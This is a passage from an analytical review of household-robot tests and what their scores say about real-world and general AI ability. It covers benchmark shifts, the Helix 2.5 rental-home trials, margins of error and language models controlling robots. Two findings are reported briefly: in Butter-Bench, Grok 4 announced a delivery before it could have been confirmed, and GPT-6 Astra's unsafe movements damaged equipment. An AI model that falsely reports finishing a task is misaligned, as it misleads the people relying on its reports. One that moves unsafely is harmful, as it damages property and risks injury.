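Other studies show that scores fall sharply when the test differs from training. These studies measure how well a policy handles changed conditions, which are also a problem for robots in real homes. They don't measure sim-to-real transfer, because both the higher and the lower score come from a simulator.

The standard LIBERO test repeats the training tasks with only tiny shifts in where the objects start. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the objects, their positions, the instructions, the tasks and the surroundings. Policies that had scored above 90% fell to zero under some of these changes. In one test, the researchers replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, and the policy picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, it grasped at the empty spot. It also made nearly the same movements when the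 instruction was a string of random letters.

The effect depends on the type of change. Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026) report in *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* that π0.5 succeeded in 96.4% of LIBERO-PRO trials with reworded instructions but only 26.6% with swapped object positions. The first figure does not necessarily show good language understanding, because a policy that ignores the instruction and repeats a memorised movement would also do well when only the wording changes.

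Gökmen and colleagues also found that policies can often make the right movement but aim it at the wrong place. They developed a way to steer a policy towards a target without retraining it. On a real robot arm, this raised the average score from 32% to 79%. On RoboLab's 120 simulated tasks, π0.5 improved from 26.4% to 33.1%, although the researchers took the target positions directly from the simulator. Some scores are therefore low because the policy fails to choose the right object rather than because it lacks manual skill.

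X Square Robot separated training from testing more strictly. It trained policies on demonstrations in a simulated green-screen booth, then tested them in similar conditions and in varied ones. Depending on the task, the variations included backgrounds, lighting, objects, instructions and the type of gripper. The full-task success rate of the company's own best policy fell from 53.9% in similar conditions to 34.3% in varied ones. Its success rate fell from 97.5% to 87.5% at putting fruit in a basket, and from 90% to zero at putting a cup on a plate.

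Yang and colleagues tested policies trained only on real recordings, so none of them could have memorised the simulated scenes. The best, π0.5, succeeded in 28.0% of trials with the default instructions and 15.3% with vague ones. On two easy tasks, it succeeded at least 90% of the time when the lighting changed but only 60% when the wrist camera was moved. Results for single tasks are imprecise because, with ten trials, a success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 30 points either way.

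Such changes can also affect how policies compare. In picking tests by Kim and colleagues, the older π0 came within 1% of π0.5 when the instructions used verbs common in the training data. With less common wording, the gap was 14%. A simulator that used only familiar phrases would make the two policies look almost equal.

### What a simulated score supports

Simulated scores can roughly rank policies by real-world performance if researchers have checked the simulator against real robots, using similar policies and tasks. The evidence is strongest for tasks that involve moving rigid objects on a table. Even for these tasks, a small difference in score is weak evidence that one policy is better than another, and a ranking from one set of conditions may not hold in others.

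A simulated score rarely supports a claim about the level of real performance. The policies in *DREAM* and X2Real generally did better in reality than in simulation, whereas some policies that scored above 90% on LIBERO did badly on real robots. Since simulation can understate or overstate real performance, no standard correction turns a simulated percentage into a real one.

There is little evidence yet that BEHAVIOR or RoboCasa365 scores predict how systems would rank on real robots or how well they would perform. X Square Robot notes that both benchmarks cover many tasks but do not tie their scores to real performance. The BEHAVIOR winner's score therefore shows only how well it did in that simulator. Still, the improvement since 2025 is large enough that some of it would probably carry over to real robots. Better ordering of steps should carry over more easily than better grasping, because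 it depends less on friction and contact.

This weakens arguments about danger that start from a simulated score. The glasses task had a score of zero in simulation and a 70% success rate on a real robot, so a low simulated score is poor evidence that robots cannot do a chore. A high score is equally poor evidence that they can do it in a stranger's home, particularly if the policy was trained and tested in the same simulator.

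## Results from robots in unfamiliar homes

The most direct way to find out whether a robot can work in an unfamiliar home is to test it in one. Physical Intelligence reported such tests in April 2025 and April 2026, and Figure reported another in September 2026. Each company chose its own chores and definition of success, so their success rates don't show a trend.

### π0.5 and the first hundred homes

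Physical Intelligence tested π0.5, the VLA that the 2025 BEHAVIOR winners later adapted, on wheeled robots in homes absent from its training data. The robots had to put dishes in the sink, make a bed or clear a bedroom floor. π0.5 does its own planning by generating the next step in words, such as "pick up the pillow". It then generates joint movements to carry out that step, one second at a time.

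The company kept the test homes out of the training data, but the model had practised the same kinds of chores elsewhere. Its training data included about 400 hours from the same type of mobile robot, recordings from stationary robots in many other homes, data from further robot types, and captioned images and other material from the web. To find out what each source contributed, the company trained versions of the model without it:

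| Training data | Cleaning tasks | Putting new kinds of objects in a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without web data | 82% | 74% |
| Without data from other robot types | 67% | 49% |
| Without stationary robots in other homes | 57% | 31% |

Removing the recordings from other homes reduced performance the most. The web data made almost no difference to cleaning, but it helped the robot recognise kinds of objects it had never handled.

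These success rates include partial credit because they average over subtasks, for example by measuring the percentage of objects that end up in the right place. The announcement does not include the number of trials or the judges' identities, so the figures have no margin of error.

Physical Intelligence also varied the number of homes in the training data. With about 100 homes, π0.5 did nearly as well as a comparison model trained on data from the test homes. Unfamiliar rooms were apparently no longer the main obstacle for these chores. π0.5 still made mistakes in choosing steps and carrying them out, but it would probably have made most of them in a familiar home too.

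### π0.7 and chores without demonstrations

*π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes the model that Physical Intelligence released a year later. Robot companies often train on carefully selected demonstrations, because a policy that learns from a mixture of good and bad ones tends to average them. π0.7 also learns from failures and clumsy attempts, using labels to distinguish them from the rest. The labels can include a recording's length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a note of any mistakes. During operation, the robot's prompt specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. A second model can also generate a picture of how the scene should look a little later, for example with the fridge door open, which the policy uses as a goal.

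The researchers tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. Each of the 14 scenarios had three to six instructions, for tasks such as tidying up or wiping a spill. The score was the percentage of all instructions the robot followed correctly, so it also included credit for unfinished work. π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and the intermediate π0.6. Six rooms are a small sample of homes, no matter how many times the robot was tested in each.

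π0.7 also seems to pay more attention to what people tell it. Some policies with high LIBERO scores ignored changes to their instructions, as the LIBERO-PRO tests showed. Ai and colleagues asked π0.7 to do the reverse of a habit in its training data by putting the dishes in the trash and the trash in the dish bin. It managed this far better than the earlier models.

The model has more trouble with new chores than with new homes. Ai and colleagues report success rates that are often above 90% for tasks in the training data, and between 60% and 80% for new tasks or a familiar task on a different robot. They say it is hard to tell which tasks are really new to a model with so much training data. For instance, they recorded no robot demonstrations of cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, but similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in datasets from other groups.

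Using the air fryer was too complex for π0.7 to manage from a single request, so a person talked it through steps such as opening the air fryer and picking up the sweet potato. The researchers then trained a planner on the instructions from these sessions, and the robot did about as well without the person. Nobody had to demonstrate the movements, so this result is closer to the coffee test than anything π0.5 did. But someone still had to know the steps in advance, and the coffee test requires the robot to work them out itself.

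One experiment compared π0.7 with human operators. The researchers moved the shirt-folding task to a pair of larger industrial arms, on which they had collected no laundry data, and π0.7 succeeded in 80% of trials. Ten experienced operators, folding shirts with those arms by remote control for the first time, succeeded in 80.6%.

### Helix 2.5 in thirty rented homes

In September 2026, Figure's chief executive announced the largest of the three tests. "We rented 30 homes in the Bay Area", Adcock (2026) wrote, adding that the company's humanoid was working in them without any new training. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of Figure's write-up, gives the counts:

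| Chore | Condition for success | With broad pretraining | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | All four folded and in the basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Making a bed | Pillows and upper duvet corners in place, duvet flat | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| All three | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

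Figure's own text gives the last figure as 9%, and most news reports repeat that, but the counts work out at 8.3%.

Figure scored these trials more strictly than Physical Intelligence scored its own. It gave no partial credit, so a robot that put away 14 of 15 toys failed. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a report by Tencent's technology desk (腾讯科技), adds that a single safety intervention by a person also counted as failure. The time limit was one minute per toy and three minutes per towel.

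The company collected no data in the 30 homes and reserved the toys, towels and bedding for the test. An AI model and then human reviewers checked that none of these objects appeared in the training data for the three chores. The robot worked with the homes' own sofas and beds. Before each trial, staff scattered the toys, dropped the towels in a heap or messed up the bedding, without trying to reproduce an earlier arrangement.

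Figure calls the result "zero-shot", a term for doing something without specific training. Figure had not trained the model in these homes or with these objects, but it had trained it for the chores. As PyTorchKR points out, Figure trained a separate policy for each chore on data from other places, so no single version of the model did all three.

All three policies started from a model that Figure had pretrained on Index, its collection of videos of people doing everyday tasks. The comparison policies had the same design and chore data but started from random weights. Since only the pretraining differed, the gap between 8% and 56% is strong evidence that learning from people's movements helped the robot. Unlike its predecessor Helix 02, Helix 2.5 did not start from a model trained on images and text, so it is a robot policy but not a VLA as defined earlier.

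It is harder to judge how new the chores were to the pretrained model. According to *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, none of the three chores made up more than 1.90% of the pretraining data. But people had already uploaded over 16 million videos to Index when Figure launched it publicly in August. If the percentage refers to the number of videos, 1.90% would be about 300,000. Training on that many videos of people making beds would give a model plenty of relevant data, even if the robot had never been in the bedroom where it was tested.

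Figure also reports that Helix 2.5, using half as much chore data, matched the success rate of Helix 02, which had learned from data collected in the place where Figure tested it. This fits the π0.5 result, in which training in the test homes helped little. But the two Helix models also differ in their pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an unfamiliar home.

智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes the test as blind, which usually means that the people judging a trial don't know which policy is running. Blinding would make the comparison between the two policies fairer, but the 56% would still depend on Figure's choice of chores, homes and time limits.

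The four hours of video that Adcock posted are only a partial check on the results. In one demonstration, folding four towels took more than five minutes. At that pace, the 87 successful towel trials alone would fill over seven hours. In another demonstration, according to 智东西, a person handed the robot the basket for the toys. The robot missed the last toy on its first attempt, then changed its angle and picked it up.

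### The margin of error on 56%

With 237 successes in 420 independent trials, the standard error would be

√(0.564 × 0.436 ÷ 420) ≈ 0.024

and the 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either way, would run from about 52% to 61%.

The trials were not independent, though. Figure ran an average of 14 in each home, and trials in the same home shared lighting, floor and furniture. If a bed stands too close to the wall for the robot to walk around it, every bed-making trial in that home becomes harder. Similarly, polling 14 members of each of 30 families reveals less about a city than polling 420 strangers.

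Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of trials per home, and ρ measures how alike the results within a home are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different homes) to 1 (identical). The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. With *m* = 14 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 2.3 and the interval widens to about 49–64%. With ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 4.9, the interval widens to about 46–67%, and the 420 trials contain about as much information as 86 independent ones.

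爱范儿 reports that Figure's executives emphasised in the launch video that the robot had succeeded in every home. That claim is weaker than it sounds, because a robot with only a 20% chance of success in each trial would have about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 independent attempts in a home.

None of these intervals accounts for the choice of chores. Success ranged from 40% for toys to 67% for beds, so a different set of three chores could have changed the average by more than the sampling error. All 30 homes were also rentals in one part of California. The benefit of pretraining is much more certain than the 56% figure, because clustering could not plausibly explain a 48-point gap.

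### How small errors add up

A chore with many steps gives a robot many chances to fail. If a chore has ten steps and the robot succeeds at each 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the chore in about 35% of trials (0.9¹⁰). To complete it in 90% of trials, the robot would need to succeed at each step about 99% of the time.

Reversing the same calculation gives the success rate per item. If a task consists of *k* equally difficult items, this is the full-task success rate to the power of 1/*k*. For Helix 2.5, that gives about 94% per toy (assuming 14 toys), 89% per towel, and 91% for each of the two pillows and two duvet corners. Tidying toys had the lowest full-task success rate but, by this estimate, the highest success rate per item. The robot probably failed at it most often because there were more toys than towels.

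The scores of 83% and 56% therefore don't show that π0.5 was better than Helix 2.5. If Helix 2.5 had received credit for each toy, it might well have scored over 90% on its worst chore. Similarly, a robot that followed 90% of its instructions in the π0.7 test would complete only about 53% of the six-step scenarios.

The steps in a real task are not independent, which can raise or lower the completion rate. Suppose a robot is perfect in half of all homes and succeeds at 80% of steps in the other half. It averages 90% per step but completes about 55% of ten-step tasks, rather than the 35% expected if every step had an independent 90% chance of success. Nearly all of the completed tasks are in the easy homes. In the difficult homes, the robot finishes about one task in ten.

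Recovery from mistakes matters even more. If a robot with 90% reliability per step notices each failure and can retry once with the same chance of success, its reliability rises to 99% per step and about 90% over ten steps. Helix 2.5 can step back, change its stance or walk to the other side of the bed when something goes wrong, so its 56% already includes many such recoveries. Some mistakes, such as dropping a glass or burning an onion, allow no second attempt.

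In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) estimate that a robot costing around $20,000 would have a large consumer market if it could do laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability. By the same rough calculation, tidying 14 toys with 90% reliability requires 99.2% reliability per toy, so Helix 2.5 would have to cut its uncorrected errors to about an eighth of their current rate.

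Figure expects more data to bring such improvements. It trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, with the largest set eight times the size of the smallest. The models' errors in predicting the robot's next movements fell so smoothly that the company could forecast the largest model's result from the smaller ones. But the errors were measured on recorded data, and the trend doesn't show how many more toys would end up in the basket.

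### Holson's challenges

While the 56% measures how often a robot succeeds at a few chores, Benjie Holson's Humanoid Olympic Games measured how many difficult tasks a robot could do at all. Within months, robots had completed 11 of his 15 challenges, and Holson shortened his 15-year forecast for home robots. Scientific American reported these results along with Holson's caveat that success in one setting doesn't guarantee success with a different table, lighting or socks.

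The details support his caution. According to Rivière and Denain, Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded at its Olympic tasks only about 52% of the time on average, with less than nine hours of task-specific training data for most tasks. One robot opened a lock with a key, which Holson called "a crazy hard precision skill especially without any force sensing". But it oriented the key correctly without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on that lock.

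π0.7 has since weakened one objection to these results, that each trick needs its own specially trained model. Ai and colleagues report that it made a peanut butter sandwich, turned a shirt inside out and drove through a door about as well as models trained for each task. These tasks were in its training data, so the result shows breadth within one model. It doesn't answer the worry about different tables and socks.

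### Progress on other chores

Rivière and Denain reviewed six household chores in February 2026 and graded the best available robot for each, on a scale from "early research stage" to "production deployment":

| Chore | Grade | Main gap in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking simple meals | Early research stage | No complete pasta or salad recipe |
| Watering plants | Significant limits in lab | Spills, and no tests with new plants |
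| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No robot did the whole job |
| Taking out the trash | Significant limits in lab | No robot removed the bag from its bin or closed it |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | Little evidence on new types of clothing |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Frequent failures on the first try |

There was good evidence of transfer to new homes only for laundry and tidying, and most of it came from Physical Intelligence. Figure's robot had loaded a dishwasher and tidied a sofa area, but apparently in familiar places. Rivière and Denain advise readers not to assume transfer unless a company demonstrates it.

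Later results have filled some of these gaps. Figure lacked evidence of transfer in February, but Helix 2.5 now provides it, at least for towels, toys and beds. π0.7 can replace the bag in a trash can, which was part of what was missing from the trash task. It can also peel vegetables and slice a zucchini, whereas people had already peeled and cut the ingredients in the best cooking demonstrations that Rivière and Denain found.

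Cooking is probably still the furthest from a usable product. Rivière and Denain define the task as requiring the robot to learn a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations. Coaching π0.7 through putting a sweet potato in an air fryer is a step in that direction, but it is much simpler than making a carbonara. A test in a tidy rental may also miss ways that kitchens change, such as the dried food on a plate and the nearly full dishwasher that Rivière and Denain mention.

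Speed is less of a problem. Robots took two to ten times as long as people to do most of these chores, but that hardly matters if the owner is out.

### Company tests and paying customers

All three tests in unfamiliar homes come from the companies that built the robots. The companies chose the chores and decided when the robot was ready and whether to publish. A company whose robot had failed in 30 homes would have little reason to announce it, so the published results are probably better than those from a random sample of attempts would be. The RoboArena comparisons avoid some of this bias by spreading the testing across several laboratories, but they don't test robots in strangers' homes.

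Customers can provide some outside check, since they stop paying for a robot that doesn't work. DYNA Robotics has the strongest commercial record in Rivière and Denain's review. Its robot folded more than 200,000 towels for ten business clients in three months, and 99% passed quality control. The robot was far more reliable than Helix 2.5, but the towels were uniform and it did not have to walk around a bedroom to find them. Loki Robotics ran cleaning robots on campuses and in offices for over six months, and it acknowledges that remote operators had to handle many unusual situations.

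Remote operation also makes home sales hard to interpret. 1X opened pre-orders for its $20,000 humanoid Neo in October 2025. 爱范儿 reported that, as of September 2026, Neo still depended on remote operators with virtual reality headsets for almost anything complicated, including fetching water from the fridge and folding a sweater. For these tasks, a person did the planning and often steered the hands. Even a perfect record in customers' homes would be weak evidence of what the robot can do alone, unless 1X disclosed how often an operator took over.

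## How much of a household score reflects general ability

The tests in rented homes measure how often robots fail at chores, but not how many of those failures come from poor reasoning. A robot may also fail because it moves imprecisely, lacks a sense of touch, has too little training data for the situation, or has a body that can't do the job. Only poor reasoning is clearly a matter of general capability. If the other causes explain most failures, a household score is a poor guide to how capable AI is overall.

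### Why robots fail at chores

In the failure review by Larchenko and colleagues, poor dexterity accounted for about half of the 2026 policy's failures. The team used the label "reasoning" only when the robot needed a step that wasn't obvious, such as regrasping a knife by its handle. These labels describe what a reviewer could see, though, and a bad grasp might come from weak motor control, a lack of touch sensing or a gap in the training data.

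Gaps in the training data can look like low general ability. The team's 2025 entry earned 0.76 partial credit for cooking bacon, and the 2026 policy earned none. In seven of the ten trials, the bacon was on a fridge shelf about 41 cm lower than in the training demonstrations. A person who can cook bacon would also check the lower shelf. The policy also scored zero in the other three trials, so the shelf is probably only part of the explanation.

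Household scores also depend on hardware. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), the SenseNova team let the language model GPT-6 Astra control eight real robots. On one robot, both attempts to collect flowers ended when the torso overheated. On another, the finger joints stalled and reached 62 °C. Camera placement determined the outcome of a third task, putting a flower in a vase. A one-armed robot failed because its wrist camera could not see the mouth of the vase. On a two-armed robot, Astra moved the free arm until that arm's camera had a clear view, then inserted the flower.

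Astra moved rigid objects successfully in 17 of 18 trials, folded cloth in two of four trials on one of the arms, and inserted a plug in none of 11 attempts across three robots. The same model controlled the robot each time, so differences in general ability cannot explain why its success rate varied so much between tasks.

Other failures clearly came from the model's thinking. The SenseNova team built a simulated apartment in which time keeps running while the model thinks. Astra opened the fridge to store milk, moved on to carrying fruit and left the door open for almost eight minutes. It kept pushing an unfamiliar tap that it needed to turn, and the sink overflowed. It correctly decided to switch off the burner once an egg had set, but did so about 90 seconds too late. The team chose these episodes as illustrations, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen.

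### Moravec's paradox and the sense of touch

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is fairly easy to make a computer play checkers or take an intelligence test like an adult, but very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He explained that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving in animals, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. Walking through a kitchen feels easy because the brain does the enormous amount of computation unconsciously.

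If Moravec was right, a machine with excellent abstract reasoning might still be hopeless at housework, and its failure would reveal little about its reasoning. But his paradox describes the machines people have built so far and need not hold for future ones. Scarce data could also explain much of it, since the internet contains vast amounts of text but almost no recordings of what muscles and fingertips do. If so, the gap between reasoning and physical skill should narrow as companies collect more data on movement. The large benefit that Figure's robot got from videos of people fits this prediction.

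Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, argues in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that video is the wrong kind of data because human skill depends on touch. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and he describes an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to light a match. Video doesn't record what hands feel, so Brooks expects humanoids that learn mainly from video to remain clumsy, however much of it they get.

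The main reply is that robots with only cameras have already done things that seemed to need force sensing, including the key-and-lock task in Holson's challenges. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave nine general language models control of a pair of real robot arms. One task was to stack bowls by pinching their thin rims. The gripper's position sensor gave almost the same reading whether it held a rim or nothing, so the better models checked their grip by lifting the bowl a little and looking. Five models completed the task in at least 70% of trials. The other four often misread the sensor and let go of bowls they were holding, and they completed it in at most 25%.

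So careful reasoning can replace some of the information that touch would provide. It didn't help Astra with plugs, where the last few millimetres depend on contact that a camera can barely see. Brooks's argument looks too strong for bowls and keys but may well hold for tighter fits. None of these experiments compared the same robot with and without touch sensors, so we don't know what share of the failures better touch sensing would prevent.

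### Butter-Bench

One way to isolate reasoning is to use a robot so simple that motor control hardly matters. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing company Andon Labs, used a small wheeled base with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray, but no arms. A language model chose from high-level actions such as driving a certain distance, going to a point on the map, taking a photo, sending a message, waiting and returning to the charger. Existing navigation software turned the driving commands into wheel movements.

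The researchers wanted to measure what the psychologist Robert Sternberg calls practical intelligence, the ability to handle messy real situations, as opposed to the analytical kind that exams test. They broke the job of delivering butter in an office into five parts and also tested the whole job:

| Task | What the robot had to do | Average of six models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
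| Search | Find the packages near the exit | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Infer | Work out from the markings which package held butter | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Absence | Notice that the user had left their desk, then ask or look elsewhere | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait | Make sure the user had taken the butter before leaving | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan | Reach the kitchen in stages of at most 4 metres | 20% | 60% | 100% |
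| Whole job | Collect the butter, deliver it and dock again within 15 minutes | 27% | 40% | 100% |

Averaged over the six tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40%, Claude Opus 4.1 37%, GPT-5 30%, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 27%, Grok 4 23% and Llama 4 Maverick 7%. Three people steering the same robot with the same tools, through a web page, averaged 95% without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand. The gap therefore can't be due to the robot's body or a lack of dexterity.

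The models failed in different ways. Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter, then docked six seconds later, before anyone could have answered. Claude Opus 4.1 identified the right bag as a likely candidate, turned to get a better view, overshot in both directions and got lost. The researchers attributed its 60% on the planning task mostly to luck. The models kept picking points in a straight line towards the kitchen, ignoring the walls, and after enough failed attempts the robot sometimes drifted around the corner.

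Some of the scoring was harsh. Claude's attempt to check the bag counted as a complete failure, although gathering more information is often sensible. The sample was also small, with five trials per task in a single environment. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12 of 30 trials and GPT-5 in 9, so their order could easily be due to chance. The gap between the models and the people is far too large to be due to chance.

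Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a version of Gemini that Google trained specifically for embodied reasoning, meaning reasoning about space, objects and actions. It succeeded in 8 of 30 trials, while the general Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that the training did not improve practical intelligence, but the evidence for that is thin, because the difference is only about one standard error. The specialised model also responds about as fast as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, and may be built on it. If so, Flash would have been the right comparison, and the researchers didn't test it. Three of the specialised model's failures at the whole job came from asking too many questions, which has little to do with space or objects.

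All of these models date from 2025, and the closest results for newer ones come from different tests. The SenseNova team found that Astra succeeded in 9 of 23 navigation and search trials on a real wheeled robot. This result isn't directly comparable with Butter-Bench, but together with the open fridge it suggests that keeping track of a home was still hard for a leading model in late 2026.

### Whose ability the score measures

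Most household benchmarks score specialised robot policies. These differ from frontier models, the most capable general systems, which are usually what people worried about catastrophe have in mind. π0.5, which the 2025 BEHAVIOR winner adapted, combines an image encoder with a language model of about 2 billion parameters and a 300-million-parameter part that produces movements. Parameters are the adjustable numbers a model learns, and frontier models have far more of them. The planner can also be small. Sharrock and colleagues note that Figure's original Helix used one with 7 billion parameters, and infer that chores such as unloading a dishwasher don't yet require more reasoning than a model of that size can do.

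Fitting a system to a fixed list of chores raised scores in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, but it can also remove much of what made the underlying language model general. The language model inside π0.5 has a vocabulary of 257,152 tokens. For their 2026 submission, Larchenko and colleagues deleted all but the 256 that represent joint positions, because the policy identifies each chore by a code and never reads words. As a result, nobody can ask the policy a question about chemistry or any other subject.

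Pretraining on text and images still helps a policy recognise unfamiliar objects, but Helix 2.5 succeeded in strangers' homes without it. This pretraining is therefore one fairly weak connection between general models and household robots.

### When a general model controls the robot

A more direct test is to remove the robot policy and let a general model choose the movements. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) used this test and found that, as of July 2026, language models' strengths barely transferred to robotics. The models made progress on parts of 40 simulated LIBERO tasks but fully completed at most 5.5% of trials.

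Two months later, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tabletop tasks. Astra chose gripper positions, as in the BEHAVIOR trials. Its average full-task success was higher than that of all 40 trained policies on the leaderboard, but it did well on different tasks from the best of them, DM0.5:

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
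|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| New objects and layouts | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Many steps | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra, a general model, succeeded in 40% of trials at a task that involved solving an equation, on which every trained policy scored zero. At inserting tubes into a rack, Astra scored zero and DM0.5, a specialist, scored 59%. The average therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Household chores are probably more like inserting tubes than solving equations, which would favor the specialist.

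GPT-5.5, an earlier general model from the same company, scored only 0.9% through the same interface, so skill with text evidently doesn't automatically carry over to robot control. Zhang and colleagues also caution that the language models received written descriptions of each task and its scoring, while the policies did not. The team had to stop testing on real robots because Astra's unsafe movements damaged equipment.

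The SenseNova team varied how much control Astra had over π0.5 on RoboDojo. Alone, π0.5 succeeded in 6.9% of trials. When Astra set subgoals and π0.5 carried them out unchecked, the success rate was 5.8%. It rose to 25.8% when Astra could review and correct π0.5's proposed movements before the robot made them, and to 54.2% when Astra also had notes it had prepared from demonstrations of the tasks.

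The robot was the same throughout, so the improvement came from Astra's supervision and preparation. This is good evidence that general ability can raise a robot's score a lot if the general model can intervene in the details. A capable planner that only issues instructions may add nothing. The last figure is harder to interpret because the notes contain task-specific knowledge that a robot in a stranger's home would lack.

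### General models that write robot programs

General models can also help by writing a robot's software before it starts work. In the 2025 round of Project Fetch, eight Anthropic researchers without robotics expertise programmed robot dogs in two teams, and the team with access to Claude took about half as long as the team without it. By 2026, models needed less human help. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an unmodified coding agent succeeded in 85% to 96% of trials on three simulated benchmarks, although the simulator gave it information that a real robot would have to infer from its cameras. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes another system whose code matched or beat human-written code on four of seven tasks.

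The most detailed study on real robots is *PyRUA-REAL* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave two coding agents, powered by models such as GPT-6 Astra, access to a pair of robot arms and asked them to develop programs for eight tasks. Most of the tasks involved blocks, rings or disks, and the closest to a household chore was folding a towel.

One agent, called the researcher, chose the approach, set the goal of each experiment and decided when to give up on an idea. The other, called the engineer, wrote the code, ran it on the robot, worked out what had gone wrong and tried again. After each experiment, the engineer reported to the researcher, which updated a shared store of facts about the robot, records of past attempts and reusable code. The language models' parameters never changed, so all the learning was in the notes and programs.

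The researchers could then freeze a finished program and run it without any language model. The program still used live camera images and could recover from mistakes that its code anticipated. The agents produced working programs of this kind for seven of the eight tasks. The time to first success ranged from 1.5 hours for collecting blocks in a bowl to 45 hours for pushing a T-shaped object into position.

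Programs often kept improving after that. For stacking and unstacking five blocks, the median time fell from 285 to 156 seconds, and success rose from 88.7% to 98.7% between two late stages of development. The frozen program was also much faster than an agent that wrote code as it went, which took 13.7 minutes on the same task and spent 10.6 of them thinking.

The eighth task was plugging in a network cable. After ten days the agents still had no program that could do it alone, and all four scripted attempts failed. When Astra made decisions between the programmed steps, 10 of 17 attempts succeeded. This is better than Astra's record with plugs on the SenseNova robots, but the agents had far longer to prepare this time.

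The headline success rate of 91.1% covers every recorded attempt during development, across many versions of the code, including those on the network cable with Astra's help. It doesn't measure how reliable a finished program is. Wang and colleagues also report an average of 84.4% for frozen programs on RoboDojo, weighting five groups of tasks equally. That average is inconsistent with the group results in their text, which are 74.0% for precision, 56.0% for tasks with many steps and 41.2% for generalization. Even perfect scores in the other two groups would give an average of only 74.2%.

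A smaller experiment tested whether earlier experience helped. On eight new simulated tasks, agents with a library of previously developed skills succeeded 40.0% of the time on average, compared with 21.3% for agents without it. Most of the gain came from three tasks, and three others showed no gain. People also helped the agents, which in one case made progress on picking up objects only after a person suggested a vision model they had overlooked.

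A frozen block-stacking program written by a general model has no general ability itself, but its score is partly evidence of that model's ability to write code, interpret photographs and diagnose failures. As general models write more robot software, a high household score could become better evidence of general ability than it was when people wrote the software. A low score would remain ambiguous, because an agent that understands what a network plug should do may still be unable to get it into the socket.

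### Correlations across models

If household scores reflected general ability, models that score higher on general tests should also score higher on household benchmarks. The ideal evidence would be scores on both for many models. Epoch AI's November 2025 analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, covers the general tests. It found that one factor explains much of the variation between models across many benchmarks. A second factor separated models that are good at long computer tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. Since robots depend on vision, a model's overall rank may not predict its rank as a robot controller.

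On most general rankings in autumn 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, but they scored below both on Butter-Bench. Llama 4 Maverick was last by a wide margin on both the general rankings and Butter-Bench. With only six models and 30 trials each, these results are consistent with a weak link between general ability and household performance, but also with a moderately strong one obscured by chance.

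Leet and colleagues tested more recent models on real robot arms, with 20 trials of each of six tasks. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest average score, 48.4%, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. The scores include partial credit, even for progress that the robot later undid. GPT-6 Astra, which graded the trials, was also one of the models tested. Newer versions generally did better than their predecessors. Opus 5.5 beat Opus 5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash beat Gemini 3.6 Flash.

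It is less clear that better reasoning was the cause. Opus 5 grasped objects about as reliably as the leading models but needed 6.7 actions on average to position its gripper, which quickly used up its limit of 40 per trial. Opus 5.5 gained about ten points when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from high to extra-high, but Astra did slightly worse at extra-high effort than in its best high-effort setting.

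Leet and colleagues plot these scores against release dates rather than against any measure of general capability. They estimate that the record doubled every 54 days between July and October 2026. That pace can't last, since a score of 48% can double only once before it reaches the maximum. More importantly, general scores were rising over the same months, so the two would correlate even if they were unconnected.

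Statisticians can check for this with a partial correlation, which removes the part of a relationship that a third variable could explain. If *G* is the general score, *H* the household score and *T* the release date, the formula is

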